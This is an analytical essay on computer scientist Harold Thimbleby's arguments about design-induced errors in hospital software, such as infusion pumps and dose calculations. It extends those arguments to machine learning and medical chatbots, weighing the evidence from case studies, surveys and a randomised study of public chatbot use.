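# Harold Thimbleby on AI and machine learning in medicine

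## Thimbleby's case against unsafe health software

Harold Thimbleby (born 1955) is a British computer scientist, an emeritus professor at Swansea University and a critic of hospital software. He argues that clinicians often take the blame for harm that badly designed, poorly tested and weakly regulated software made likely. He based this argument on infusion pumps, calculators and patient records, and has said little about AI. How far his argument applies to AI in medicine depends on what it claims about ordinary software and how good the evidence for those claims is.

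### From user interfaces to infusion pumps

Thimbleby studied physics and then computer science in London. His 1981 doctorate was in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. The field was then drifting towards psychology, but he has tended to emphasise engineering. Discussing his 2007 textbook *Press On* in Archives of IT's *Harold Thimbleby Full Interview Transcript* (2023), he said that "you've got to get the engineering right" first, because otherwise user studies only pick up the engineers' blunders. He worked at York, Stirling, Middlesex and University College London before setting up a laboratory at Swansea in 2005.

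Thimbleby turned his attention to hospitals after a car ran over one of his master's students. Visiting the student in intensive care, he saw an infusion pump (a machine that delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate) with a Post-it note telling staff not to press a certain button. He bought one of the pumps with grant money and listed about thirty faults. For example, if a nurse entering a rate of 25 paused for about five seconds after pressing 2, the pump dropped the 2, and pressing 5 then set the rate to 5.

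He was not sure at first that these were faults, since a timeout might have had some clinical purpose. So he talked to anaesthetists and spent a week in the operating theatre in the role of a porter. Some piece of computing equipment went wrong in each of the six operations he watched. In one, the ventilator crashed while the patient was paralysed, and the anaesthetist rebooted it and re-entered the patient's details. When Thimbleby asked whether he would report it, the anaesthetist answered that the patient was all right. One person's observations of six operations can't establish how often such failures happen, and the staff recovered from the failure every time. But the anaesthetist's answer suggests that incident statistics may run low because people who fix a failure themselves have little reason to record it.

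Thimbleby's 600-page book *Fix IT* (2021) collects cases of this kind and won a British Medical Association award. In 2024 he and his wife, Prue Thimbleby, published a short version, *Patient Safety — stories for a digital world*, which Swansea University describes as a quick read for busy healthcare staff (*New booklet raises concerns over computer safety threat to patients*, 2024). The Royal College of Physicians lists him as its expert adviser on IT. He has also advised the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, including some software.

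### Errors, bugs and slips

Health IT means any software that people use in care, including the software in infusion pumps, patient record systems, apps and AI systems. Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing each rule by hand. A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation. The chatbots discussed here run on large language models, which are machine-learning models of text.

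A design-induced error is a user's mistake that the design of the device or software made likely or failed to catch. In the case of the vanishing 2, for example, the nurse paused, the pump responded as programmed, and the resulting rate was wrong.

With a bug, by contrast, the software departs from its specification, and the user may have done everything correctly. Thimbleby (2018), in *When programming errors cost lives*, describes a pump that should have delivered the drug oxytocin at 36 mL per hour. The 6 key bounced, the pump registered two presses, and the rate became 366. Design cannot prevent every slip, however. If a nurse enters 60 instead of 50, and both are ordinary rates for that drug, a check on the number alone would not detect the error.

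How clearly a bug can be distinguished from a bad design depends on how clear the specification is. According to the manual for the Graseby 3400, a common hospital pump, number entry worked "like a calculator". Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, found that keying 1.2.3 on the pump gave 1.3, whereas calculators generally give 1.23. Judged against the manual, this is a bug, though the programmer may have intended it.

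Errors can also arise from a mismatch between a program and the paperwork used with it. Thimbleby, Lewis and Williams (2015) describe how staff at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow upgraded their radiotherapy software but kept using the old calculation forms. A feature of the new version changed the nature of the data in its treatment report, so a figure on the form was far too high, and a patient, Lisa Norris, received an overdose.

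### The fluorouracil overdose

Thimbleby discusses the death of a 43-year-old cancer patient in Alberta, whom Medical News Today names as Denise Melanson. On 31 July 2006 she received four days' worth of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil in about four hours. There was no antidote, and she died on 22 August. The account that follows comes from *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), which includes the arithmetic and was published by ISMP Canada, an independent non-profit body for medication safety.

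The order was for 5,250 mg over four days, and the bag held the drug at 45.57 mg per mL. The pump needed a rate in mL per hour:

5,250 mg ÷ 4 days ÷ 24 hours ÷ 45.57 mg/mL = 1.2 mL per hour

The nurse left out the division by 24:

5,250 ÷ 4 ÷ 45.57 = 28.8

The figure of 28.8 mL is the volume for one day, not one hour. The pharmacy label also showed it, as a rate per 24 hours, more prominently than the hourly rate, which followed in parentheses. So when the nurse checked the result against the label, the two matched. A second nurse, called over on the way to another task, could not find a calculator, did the calculation mentally and on a scrap of paper, and confirmed the setting, which delivered the drug 24 times too fast.

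In Thimbleby and Cairns's terms, this was a mistake rather than a slip, because the nurse entered the intended number and that number was wrong. A slip would be hitting the wrong key while knowing the right number. Software that rejects badly formed numbers would have accepted 28.8. In the Archives of IT interview, Thimbleby proposed a prompt when a new rate is ten times the old one. That probably would not have caught the error either, because this was a new infusion with no earlier rate to compare.

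Other checks would have been more likely to catch the error. The pump had no dose or rate limits for the drug and did not calculate how long the infusion would last. The bag contained about 130 mL, so a pump that divided volume by rate would have displayed a duration of four and a half hours for a four-day treatment. ISMP Canada asked manufacturers to add both features. An ordinary calculator does not track units. One that did would have shown 28.8 mL *per day*, and one with separate boxes for dose, strength and duration would have done every step, so nobody could have forgotten one.

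Software did help to catch an arithmetical error in the same case. A pharmacist made the error while reviewing the order, and a technician noticed it because the pharmacist's volume for the bag differed from the pharmacy computer's.

It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the pump. ISMP Canada listed 16 causes in order of priority. The first was a medication order that gave no hourly rate, so the nurse had to calculate one. The pump's missing safeguards were fifth and its confusing menus tenth. The menus were still bad. When ISMP Canada tested the pump and label with nurses who had not used that model before, the nurse entered wrong data in three of five runs. Although the test was very small, one of these nurses entered the fatal rate of 28.8 mL per hour and stood by it when an assistant playing the second nurse asked her to confirm it.

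### The argument and its evidence

Thimbleby's general argument, put as a series of steps, runs like this:

1. People make errors at predictable rates, however skilled they are.
2. Design can block many of these errors, or catch them before they do harm.
3. Nobody obliges manufacturers to design in this way.
4. So avoidable harm continues, and staff take the blame for it.

The claim about error rates is the easiest to accept. In *Unreliable numbers*, Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015) report that people in laboratory studies entered about 3.5% of numbers wrongly without noticing. The rate on a busy ward may well differ, but the argument holds as long as the rate is above zero. Practice does not cure the problem either. Thimbleby and Cairns point out that skilled users look at the display less because they have learnt what to expect there.

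The main evidence that better design can help comes from simulation. Thimbleby and Cairns defined an "out by 10" error as one where the device acts on a number that is at least ten times the intended number or at most a tenth of it. They simulated a user who tries to enter every number from 0.01 to 99.99 and sometimes hits a wrong key. They compared typical devices with a design that rejects malformed numbers, such as those with two decimal points. Rejecting these entries prevented between 33% and 55% of out-by-10 errors. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how often a wrong key ends the entry early instead of adding a wrong character. The paper's headline claim, that better design can halve these errors, holds only in the upper part of the range.

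The 2015 study simulated users who correct themselves, with 100 million entries for each of eight designs. Two designs in common commercial use produced wrong numbers even when the simulated user noticed every slip and tried to correct it. A user entering 1.5, for example, might press the decimal point twice, press delete once and then type 5. One of these designs ignores the second point, so the delete key removes the only point and the result is 15.

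Both studies cover only keying, and neither involved hospital staff at work. Thimbleby and Cairns say they have no data on how their design performs in real use. They add that it might backfire because users might grow careless, become flustered by the beeps, or respond to a warning by continuing to type digits until the device accepts the number.

Nobody knows how much harm better design would prevent. Thimbleby and colleagues cite an estimate of 440,000 preventable deaths a year in US hospitals, but say the share due to design is unknown. In a 2014 lecture, *Designing IT to make Healthcare Safer*, Thimbleby said preventable hospital error kills more people than diabetes, but that comparison includes errors of every kind. The only figure tied to a particular device is an estimate by other researchers that programming errors on one model of painkiller pump contributed to between 65 and 667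 US deaths a year, and no redesign would presumably prevent all of those errors.

The rest of Thimbleby's evidence consists of cases. In *Avoiding death by computer* (2009), he argued from one fatality that he considered typical, and *Fix IT* relies largely on stories. He conceded in ICT&health's *Digital health is exciting, but it also has life-threatening bugs* (2022) that most of these stories are disasters, which biases the book, but added that digital health's success stories also have very little evidence behind them. On the evidence he gives, design can prevent a real class of errors, but the size of that class is unknown. A well-documented death can establish that a check was missing without showing how many deaths the check would prevent or how many needless warnings nurses would have to dismiss.

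Thimbleby's most sweeping claim is about manufacturers. He told Swansea University that the people who program an anaesthetic machine are not required to hold any qualification, and he complained to ICT&health that digital healthcare has no equivalent of the safety tests that cars must pass, so "nobody checks it". Taken literally, that is too strong. The MHRA, which he has advised, regulates some software, and he describes in his own 2018 article how the US Food and Drug Administration recalled 150,000 devices while US Marshals seized equipment worth $1.8 million. He can still fairly complain that regulators do not require programmers to be competent and may act only once a dangerous pump is in use.

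ISMP Canada took care not to fault the nurses in the fluorouracil case, but device logs can lead investigators to blame a nurse for a device's error. Thimbleby and Cairns point out that a pump's log records the number the pump acted on, not the keys the nurse pressed. After a key bounce, an investigator may read 366 in the log and conclude that the nurse typed it. Thimbleby has given expert evidence for nurses whom prosecutors charged on the basis of faulty computer records.

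### AI in *Fix IT*

AI is a small part of Thimbleby's case. The publisher's description of *Fix IT* mentions it once, alongside medical apps and implants, as one of the new technologies that seem exciting but too often have bugs and are open to cyberattack. The book's 35 chapter titles cover topics such as overdoses, apps, risky calculations, regulation and the safety record of cars and planes, but none mentions AI or machine learning.

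In the ICT&health interview about the book, Thimbleby cited excitement over AI as an example of how hospitals misapply digital technology. He said AI can work but "isn't a panacea", and described a company that offered AI to a hospital and took its patient data. When the company was sold, the data passed to a new owner that had not signed the original agreements. That is a failure of contract and data protection, and it would have happened even if the AI had worked perfectly. He came closer to his own argument a year later, when the Archives of IT interviewer asked him about AI directly. He said people may assume an AI's diagnosis is right when it is not, and someone then has to decide whether the clinician should have ignored it.

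## Enthusiasm for AI and misplaced trust

Thimbleby uses the term "cat thinking" for his general explanation of why people trust technology too easily. He introduced it to ICT&health with a story about his own cat. The cat's purring releases hormones in the listener, who feels happy, and after that, he said, "rigorous thinking is irrelevant".

### Cat thinking

A hospital manager who enjoys a demonstration of a quick, attractive record system might take that enjoyment as a sign that the system is good. Because a good system seems to need little checking, nobody may ask who tested it or what happens when a tired nurse mistypes a dose. Manufacturers have a reason to encourage this. According to Thimbleby, they design much digital technology to make people happy rather than to be safe, because happy people buy it.

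It is sometimes reasonable to infer quality from enjoyment. If staff hate using a device, something is probably wrong with its design. But enjoyment is almost useless for detecting rare failures. The infusion pump that dropped the 2 from 25 would have worked perfectly in a demonstration unless the demonstrator happened to pause for five seconds while entering a number.

Thimbleby's distrust of excitement goes back to his doctorate. Researchers in his laboratory believed, correctly, that windows, colour displays and mice would transform office work, but he told Archives of IT that he had seen no argument for this "other than excitement".

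In a 2017 article, *Trust me, I'm a computer?*, Thimbleby argued that liking consumer devices is a poor guide to what suits a hospital. He later told ICT&health that Apple has over 1,000 people working on quality assurance in just one of its buildings, while one health app he discusses in *Fix IT* had a student programmer. People who trust their phones are relying on a great deal of testing that they never see, and a hospital app can copy the look of a phone without any of that testing.

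Cat thinking is plausible as psychology, but Thimbleby cited no experiment to support it in either interview. People can also fail to ask about safety without being charmed by the software. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) points out that developers and users often overlook risks that paper systems did not have. One of its examples is the National Early Warning Score, a chart that helps staff notice when a patient is getting worse. The electronic version prevents arithmetical mistakes, but the NHS has no agreed format for it, so staff lose the standard picture that made a decline easy to see.

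### What Thimbleby has said about AI

Thimbleby told ICT&health in January 2022 about a hospital whose patient data passed to a new owner when an AI company was sold. This was his example of misplaced excitement about AI, and he did not name the hospital or the company.

The case partly fits cat thinking, because somebody at the hospital should have asked what would happen to the data if the company changed hands, and the contract evidently did not settle it. Thimbleby blamed excitement, but he said nothing about the negotiations, and people also forget to plan for a sale when they sign contracts for dull products. So the story is better evidence that the agreement was careless than that excitement was the cause.

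A year later he was more positive. When Archives of IT asked him about the potential and risks of AI in healthcare, he began by saying that AI has made people notice existing biases. An AI system that learns from records of how hospitals treated black and white patients, or men and women, will reproduce any unfairness in those records. Once people see the unfairness in the software, he said, they can define the problem rigorously and solve it. However, this benefit depends on somebody checking the system, because a hospital that took it on trust would carry on treating patients unequally.

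He also said that some clinicians feel AI competes with their authority, so he does not think everyone in medicine is enthusiastic about it. When the interviewer asked about the next ten years, he listed AI among the things other people find exciting, but his own answer was that hospitals keep incompatible records and work in incompatible ways. He said they end up with "the mess going faster" if they computerise this without first improving it.

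### Optimism bias

Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. The Royal College of Physicians warns against it several times in its January 2026 report, mainly when discussing staffing. The government's 10 Year Health Plan for the NHS in England had cited evidence that technology could free up as much as 60% of what a staff member does. The College replied that technology alone is unlikely to solve the capacity shortage, and that many of the hoped-for gains depend on changes to the rest of the system.

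An optimist of this kind has made an estimate, so someone else can compare the 60% with what happens on a ward and correct it. In cat thinking, the buyer feels no need to estimate the risk. The motives can also differ. A health service with long waiting lists may believe in AI because it badly needs AI to work, whether or not anyone enjoys using it.

The Royal College of Physicians also writes that AI "is not a panacea", almost exactly what Thimbleby had said four years earlier. This only weakly corroborates his view, because he is the College's expert adviser on IT. The College is more hopeful than he is, and says that machine learning has already improved diagnostic accuracy in fields such as radiology and pathology. But it adds that the NHS has no successful large-scale rollout of medical AI apart from image analysis. It wants hospitals to choose AI tools to meet a clinical need, and to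 judge them first by whether patients do better. Following that advice would give buyers some protection against both cat thinking and optimism.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to studies of airline pilots. It distinguishes errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, from errors of commission, where people follow its bad advice. In 1985 an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew, who discovered the problem only when they switched the autopilot off and the aircraft rolled over and dived.

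Researchers have measured the same habit in medicine. Sujan and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors who were not heart specialists read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with the help of software. Correct suggestions made the doctors more accurate, but incorrect ones cut their accuracy from 56% to 48%. In a study of electronic prescribing, software reduced errors when it worked, but increased them by about a third when it gave wrong advice or missed a problem. These experiments predate today's chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to them, but the results show that a wrong suggestion can lead doctors to make more mistakes than they would with no suggestion.

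People can also trust a machine too much without being enthusiastic about it. The Royal College of Physicians gives the example of prescribing software that fills in a suggested dose, which can become the default even if nobody intended it to. Knowing a machine's limits may do little to prevent this. In a driving study that Sujan and colleagues cite, researchers explained the limitations of a partly self-driving car to 49 experienced drivers, who then used it on a 30-minute commute for a week. By the end, most of them had stopped watching the road and spent about 80% of the time on their phones or reading.

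Cat thinking and automation bias therefore need different remedies. A hospital can guard against cat thinking by demanding evidence before it buys a system. That would not prevent automation bias and might strengthen it, because staff have good reason to rely on a system that is nearly always right. Sujan and colleagues point out that a reliability figure does not predict what a clinician will do when the system is wrong. When Thimbleby said that people take it for granted that the AI is right, he was describing something closer to automation bias, although he did not use the term.

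### Trust in a fluent chatbot

Thimbleby did not mention chatbots in either interview, so what follows applies his idea to a technology that he was not discussing.

Chatbots look like an ideal case of cat thinking. An opinion article from BMJ, *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025), describes general-purpose chatbots as "built to please rather than to pause", since they give an answer even when caution or refusal would be safer. Chatbots also differ from the products Thimbleby had in mind, such as infusion pumps. A pump's appearance is separate from the dose it delivers, so a nurse can admire the screen and still check the number. A chatbot gives medical advice in the same sentences that please the user. Because users may feel that pleasure with every answer, long after the decision to buy or download the product, cat thinking could contribute directly to automation bias.

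Manner might count for so much because patients can judge it more easily than accuracy. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025), an interview study, draws on Lee and Moray's argument that people base their trust in a machine on how it behaves, how they think it works and what they think it is for. A patient asking about chest pain can tell whether a chatbot's answer is clear, confident and kind, but can't see how the chatbot reached it and often can't tell whether it is right. If people judge by what they can observe, they will trust a fluent chatbot more than its accuracy justifies. That accuracy may be poor. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports a study in which only 43% of chatbots' advice on what the patient should do next was correct.

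A chatbot can earn trust through endorsement as well as manner. In *AI-Enhanced Conversational Agents for Personalized Asthma Support in People With Asthma* (2026), a survey study, participants wanted trusted authorities such as their GP or an asthma charity, and not a company, to endorse a health chatbot. Asking who stands behind a product is a sensible question about safety, and a person engaged in cat thinking would not ask it. However, people who ask for an endorsement in a survey may still use whatever chatbot is on their phone.

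Doctors seem to do something like this. In a June 2025 Royal College of Physicians survey of its members, 69% of the 305 UK physicians who answered the question said they used personal access to tools such as ChatGPT for clinical questions. That figure may overstate how common the practice was, because another question about AI use in the same survey drew 571 answers. If everyone who answered that question but skipped this one was a non-user, the share would fall to about 37%. Even that would be a lot of doctors using software that, as the College notes, was not designed for healthcare.

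Yet when the Royal College of Physicians asked these doctors what worried them about using AI in their practice, 73% of the 541 physicians chose the risk of error, more than chose anything else. Twice as many said that too little regulation was a barrier to AI in the NHS as said that too much was. These answers fit poorly with cat thinking, which predicts that the question of safety will not come up. Many doctors may instead know the risk, find the tools useful anyway and have little help in managing that risk. Only 6% said they had access to training in clinical AI tools. The College blames the NHS for being slow to provide safe alternatives.

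A survey of how much people use chatbots and worry about them can't measure how often a doctor or patient follows a chatbot's wrong advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug and then looks the drug up elsewhere has used the chatbot safely. To find out whether fluency misleads people, researchers would have to give them correct and incorrect answers, each in both a polished and a plain style, and record which ones they acted on. If people followed polished wrong answers more often than plain wrong ones, that would be good evidence for extending the idea of cat thinking to chatbots.

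### Disasters and success stories

Critics can accuse Thimbleby of the opposite bias, because *Fix IT* describes mostly disasters. He told ICT&health in reply that the success stories have little evidence behind them either.

That is a fair criticism of the success stories, but the disaster stories don't establish how often the software harms patients either. Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of patients harmed and the number of times staff used the software. A collection of disasters includes only some of the harmed patients and doesn't show how often the software was used, while a collection of successes leaves out the harmed patients. Combining the two doesn't produce a rate, because nobody knows how many cases of either kind went unrecorded. It also doesn't show whether patients would have been safer with paper.

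Even his strongest cases have this limit. He told ICT&health about 73 nurses whose employers disciplined them for the same error, which turned out to be a computer problem. So many people making an identical mistake is much better evidence of a common cause than one person making it, but it does not show how often computers in other hospitals cause such mistakes. The same gap weakens his reply to the interviewer's suggestion that some digital errors might be an acceptable risk. Thimbleby answered that nobody would say this of nuclear power, and that software bugs have killed far fewer people in the nuclear industry than in healthcare. But hospitals use software on enormous numbers of people who are already ill, so total deaths are a poor measure of which industry is more careful.

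The reply works better as an argument about the burden of proof. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system doesn't need to know the rate of harm across all health software. If the seller promises a benefit without good evidence, and similar products have hurt people, the hospital has enough reason to ask for a proper test first, but not enough to conclude that the product is dangerous or that patients would be better off without it.

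Some success stories now include measurements. Great Ormond Street Hospital piloted software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, and the pilot then spread to other NHS services across London. According to the Royal College of Physicians, the evaluation covered more than 18,000 patient encounters and found that the software saved an average of 8% of consultation time. That is far more than "hope and promises", as Thimbleby described such stories in 2022. But the College's account gives only the effects on clinicians' time, and doctors may still sign notes that contain errors, such as the wrong drug.

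## What would count as evidence that medical AI is safe

*Improving Science That Uses Code* (2023) is Thimbleby's fullest account of what good evidence looks like for software in general, though it is about scientific research and not hospital equipment. He wanted scientists to take as much care over code as over statistics. He also warned that incorrect results from research code might end up in critical software such as medical diagnostics.

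### The code behind published studies

Thimbleby wrote the paper because he was worried about the computer models that guided governments during the COVID-19 pandemic. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, whose model influenced UK policy, said that its code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". When another researcher reran the program, which had about 25,000 lines, the results were mostly within 5% of the originals. Thimbleby pointed out that a program with a bug would also pass this test, because it would give the same wrong answer each time. He argued that a better test would be for a second team to write its own program from the published description and compare the results.

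He then ran a pilot survey to see how common such problems were. He read 32 papers from July 2020, 18 of them from two digital-medicine journals and 14 from *Royal Society Open Science*. None gave evidence that its authors had tested their code properly. Twelve made at least some code available. Another eight offered it on request, but he had received none 2 years and 11 months after asking. Of the 26 papers in journals with a policy on code, 11 clearly breached it, and one paper linked to an empty repository.

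The survey is small, and Thimbleby did not choose the papers at random. According to his data page, *Survey of software engineering in code used in published papers* (2021), he picked papers whose titles implied that the research used code, and assessed them himself. He warns that scores for individual papers are "inevitably noisy". Authors who tested their code without mentioning it would also have counted against the total. He did not check whether any of the programs gave wrong answers, since most had too little documentation for him to know what a right answer would be. The survey is therefore good evidence that readers could not check the code, but it does not measure how often the results were wrong.

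It also provides little evidence about medical AI specifically, because the paper's tables do not separate studies that used machine learning from the rest. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) examined AI in healthcare directly in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, using an automated search of 2,610 papers from 2018 to 2024. They found that 74% relied on private data or did not share their code. That figure may be somewhat too high, because when they checked 30 papers by hand, half used public data, whereas the automated search had found only a third. Privacy law gives medical researchers a good reason to withhold patient records, but a much weaker one for withholding code.

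Thimbleby had noticed the problem in machine learning twenty years earlier. For *Give your computer's IQ a boost* (2003), his review of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in Times Higher Education, he emailed every paper's authors to ask whether he could have their system. He received more than 100 replies. Leaving aside the purely theoretical papers, about a third of the authors said their systems were unavailable, often because the code was unfinished or belonged to a company. He admitted he was guilty of this too. He was otherwise enthusiastic about machine learning and expected it to change how people use computers "dramatically". Wolter and Veeramacheneni examined the code links in papers from the field's main conferences and, in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025), were still asking for better engineering.

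In the 2023 paper, Thimbleby mentions AI only in passing. He lists AI and machine learning among the computational dependencies that scientists often leave unstated and unexplored. Elsewhere he is more favourable. He makes the same point about hidden biases as in his Archives of IT interview, and adds that AI might help to detect scientific misconduct. One of the paper's opening quotations comes from a *Nature* editorial about ChatGPT, but the quoted line is about openness in science, and Thimbleby does not discuss chatbots himself.

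### Software Engineering Boards and RAP+

Thimbleby's main remedy is the Software Engineering Board, which would review the code behind research as an ethics board reviews its ethics. Practising software engineers would sit on the board, and each university might have at least one such board. It would advise researchers from the start and could require particular methods, such as automated tests or a full record of changes to the code. Journals and funders would ask for a statement from the board. A low-risk project might need only a checklist, while a model that could steer national health policy would get much closer scrutiny.

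One objection to Software Engineering Boards is that they mean more paperwork. Thimbleby replied that few people consider ethics boards disproportionately onerous, though many researchers might dispute that. He presented no trial of a Software Engineering Board and acknowledged that someone still needs to study how well the idea works.

His other remedy, RAP+, extends the reproducible analytical pipeline (RAP), which UK government statisticians use. In a RAP, a program carries out every step from the raw data to the published figures, so nobody copies numbers by hand. Thimbleby's example of the danger is the bank JP Morgan Chase, which lost over $6 billion on trades after staff ran a model by pasting data between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two rates when the modeller had intended their average. RAP+ adds the research code and its documentation to the pipeline so that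 other people can inspect and rerun them too. Thimbleby wrote his own paper this way, using a program to count the 264 authors in his survey and insert the number into the text.

Both remedies could apply to medical AI, though he did not design either specifically for it. Suppose a team trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. A Software Engineering Board could ask whether X-rays of the same patient might be in both the training data and the test data, which would make the test too easy. With RAP+, an outsider could reproduce the published accuracy from the original images. If the team had dropped 200 blurred images, the pipeline would record it.

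Data leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into the training data, is common in at least one area of medicine. It makes a model appear more accurate than it is. *REFORMS*, a project on standards for research that uses machine learning, cites a review of 24 papers on predicting premature birth, 21 of which had leakage. The review was about over-sampling, where researchers add extra copies or imitations of rare cases to balance their data. If they do this before setting the test cases aside, near-duplicates of the same patient can end up in both the training and test data. The program does what its author intended, but the intention was mistaken. Thimbleby calls this an "intentional bug", and a competent reviewer could catch it by reading the code.

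A checklist would take fewer resources than a board. *REFORMS* (2023) provides a list of 32 questions agreed on by 19 researchers from several disciplines. However, as Wu and colleagues point out, authors can fill in a checklist wrongly. For example, authors who are unaware of data leakage in their study will report that there is none.

Both of Thimbleby's remedies would be harder to apply to research on commercial chatbots. A board could review the researchers' questions and scoring, but usually not the company's model. If the company later withdraws or changes that model, rerunning the pipeline may give different answers even though the researchers did everything properly.

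### Correct code and a wrong model

A reviewer can read the rule that handles each keypress in an infusion pump and check whether it is right. A machine-learning model's behaviour depends instead on numbers that the code derives from data, so a reviewer can confirm that the fitting went as planned and still not know what the model learned from the data.

Wu and colleagues describe research in which models trained on medical images from several sources often learned to recognise the hospital system instead of the relevant clinical features. Such a model can still do well in a test, because if one hospital treats much sicker patients, recognising its images helps to predict disease. At a new hospital that clue is useless, and the model may fail even though its code is correct. Researchers have to test the model on patients from elsewhere to discover this.

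Thimbleby acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where he distinguishes internal validity (the code does what the paper claims) from external validity (the code represents correct science). His proposals mostly protect internal validity. He also has a section on over-fitting, matching the available data so closely that predictions about new data suffer. In his example, a straight line passes near a set of points and a complicated curve passes exactly through all of them. Just outside the range of the data, the line predicts 0.5 and the curve predicts −41.8.

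Thimbleby was mainly concerned that scientists over-fit by hand, adjusting a program until it gives the results they expect. Machine-learning researchers guard against over-fitting by testing the model on data they held back from training. But if they try fifty versions on the same held-back data and publish the best one, they have started to fit the model to that data too.

Thimbleby came closer to medical AI in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022), a plan for studying software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. The group lists over-fitting among the hazards. It also notes that the Welsh Ambulance Service receives few cardiac arrest calls in Welsh, so the software might have too little data to learn from. The group therefore wanted the manufacturer to show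 that the system could handle those calls. This would form part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case can include code review, but it must also cover the patients, the staff and the setting.

Code review is necessary, but not sufficient, for a medical AI system that could do serious harm. A clinical trial may be too small to detect rare failures, and its results apply to the version tested, not to later software updates. For common outcomes, which a trial can measure, it is reasonable to argue that good trial results are enough without code review. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that patients do better.

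### How many successful tests are enough

A hypothetical example, which is not Thimbleby's, shows how hard it is to rule out rare failures. Suppose a chatbot answers 300 test cases without a dangerous mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

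(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* cases with no failures, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The real rate could be far lower than 1%, or even zero, but the test has not shown that. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 dangerous mistakes in a million consultations. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the chatbot would have to handle about 30,000 cases without a failure.

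Even this assumes that the test cases resemble the patients who will use the chatbot. Results from three hundred neatly written cases are weak evidence of how it will perform with people who leave out a symptom or describe it badly.

Ordinary software is sometimes much easier to test than a chatbot, because nobody can list everything a patient might type to a chatbot. In their pump study, Thimbleby and Cairns could simulate every entry because there were only 9,999 numbers to try.

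The rule also limits what Thimbleby's own survey can establish. He found no evidence of proper testing in 32 papers, but even if he had chosen them at random, the true rate of proper testing could be as high as about 9%.

### Testing chatbots with the people who use them

Salisbury (2026) reported in the BMJ column *AI medical chatbots* that chatbots which do very well in medical exams reached the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases when dealing with real people. The figure comes from a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

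Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then assigned 1,298 people in the UK at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a site such as the NHS website. Each group produced 600 responses.

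The chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full text of a scenario. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do next.

Salisbury's figure of 43% for correct advice on what to do next actually measures how often the participants chose the right response, including a control group without chatbots. The chatbots on their own chose correctly 56.3% of the time, so they were much better at naming conditions than at judging urgency.

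In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people had not told them enough. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. The chatbots also mentioned wrong conditions alongside the right ones, and participants were not good at telling them apart. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in the participants' final answers.

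Bean and colleagues call for research into why people fail when they use these tools. Salisbury asks, "Is it really the humans who are failing?" Thimbleby's idea of design-induced error suggests that often they aren't. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions, and a chatbot that answers too soon doesn't find out what the patient left out. In some cases the user had done nothing wrong. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

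The study supports testing software with its users, but it complicates Thimbleby's view that the engineering has to come first. An engineer who checked only whether the chatbots could name the condition would have thought them nearly ready, but the largest failure appeared once people used them. Thimbleby's work with Sujan fits this result better. Their group complains that many studies of medical AI look at the algorithm and neglect the service around it, and plans to measure how quickly cardiac arrests are recognised and acted on in a simulated call centre.

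Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient, a common and cheap way to test medical chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is awkward for Thimbleby, whose best evidence about number entry comes from simulated users. It doesn't refute his work on pumps, though, because hitting a wrong key is much easier to simulate than deciding which symptoms to mention.

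The study has limits. The participants were reading about an illness, not suffering from one, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic. The researchers also collected the data between August and October 2024, so the chatbots they tested are now old. One of the researchers replied in *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written for Gavi, that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

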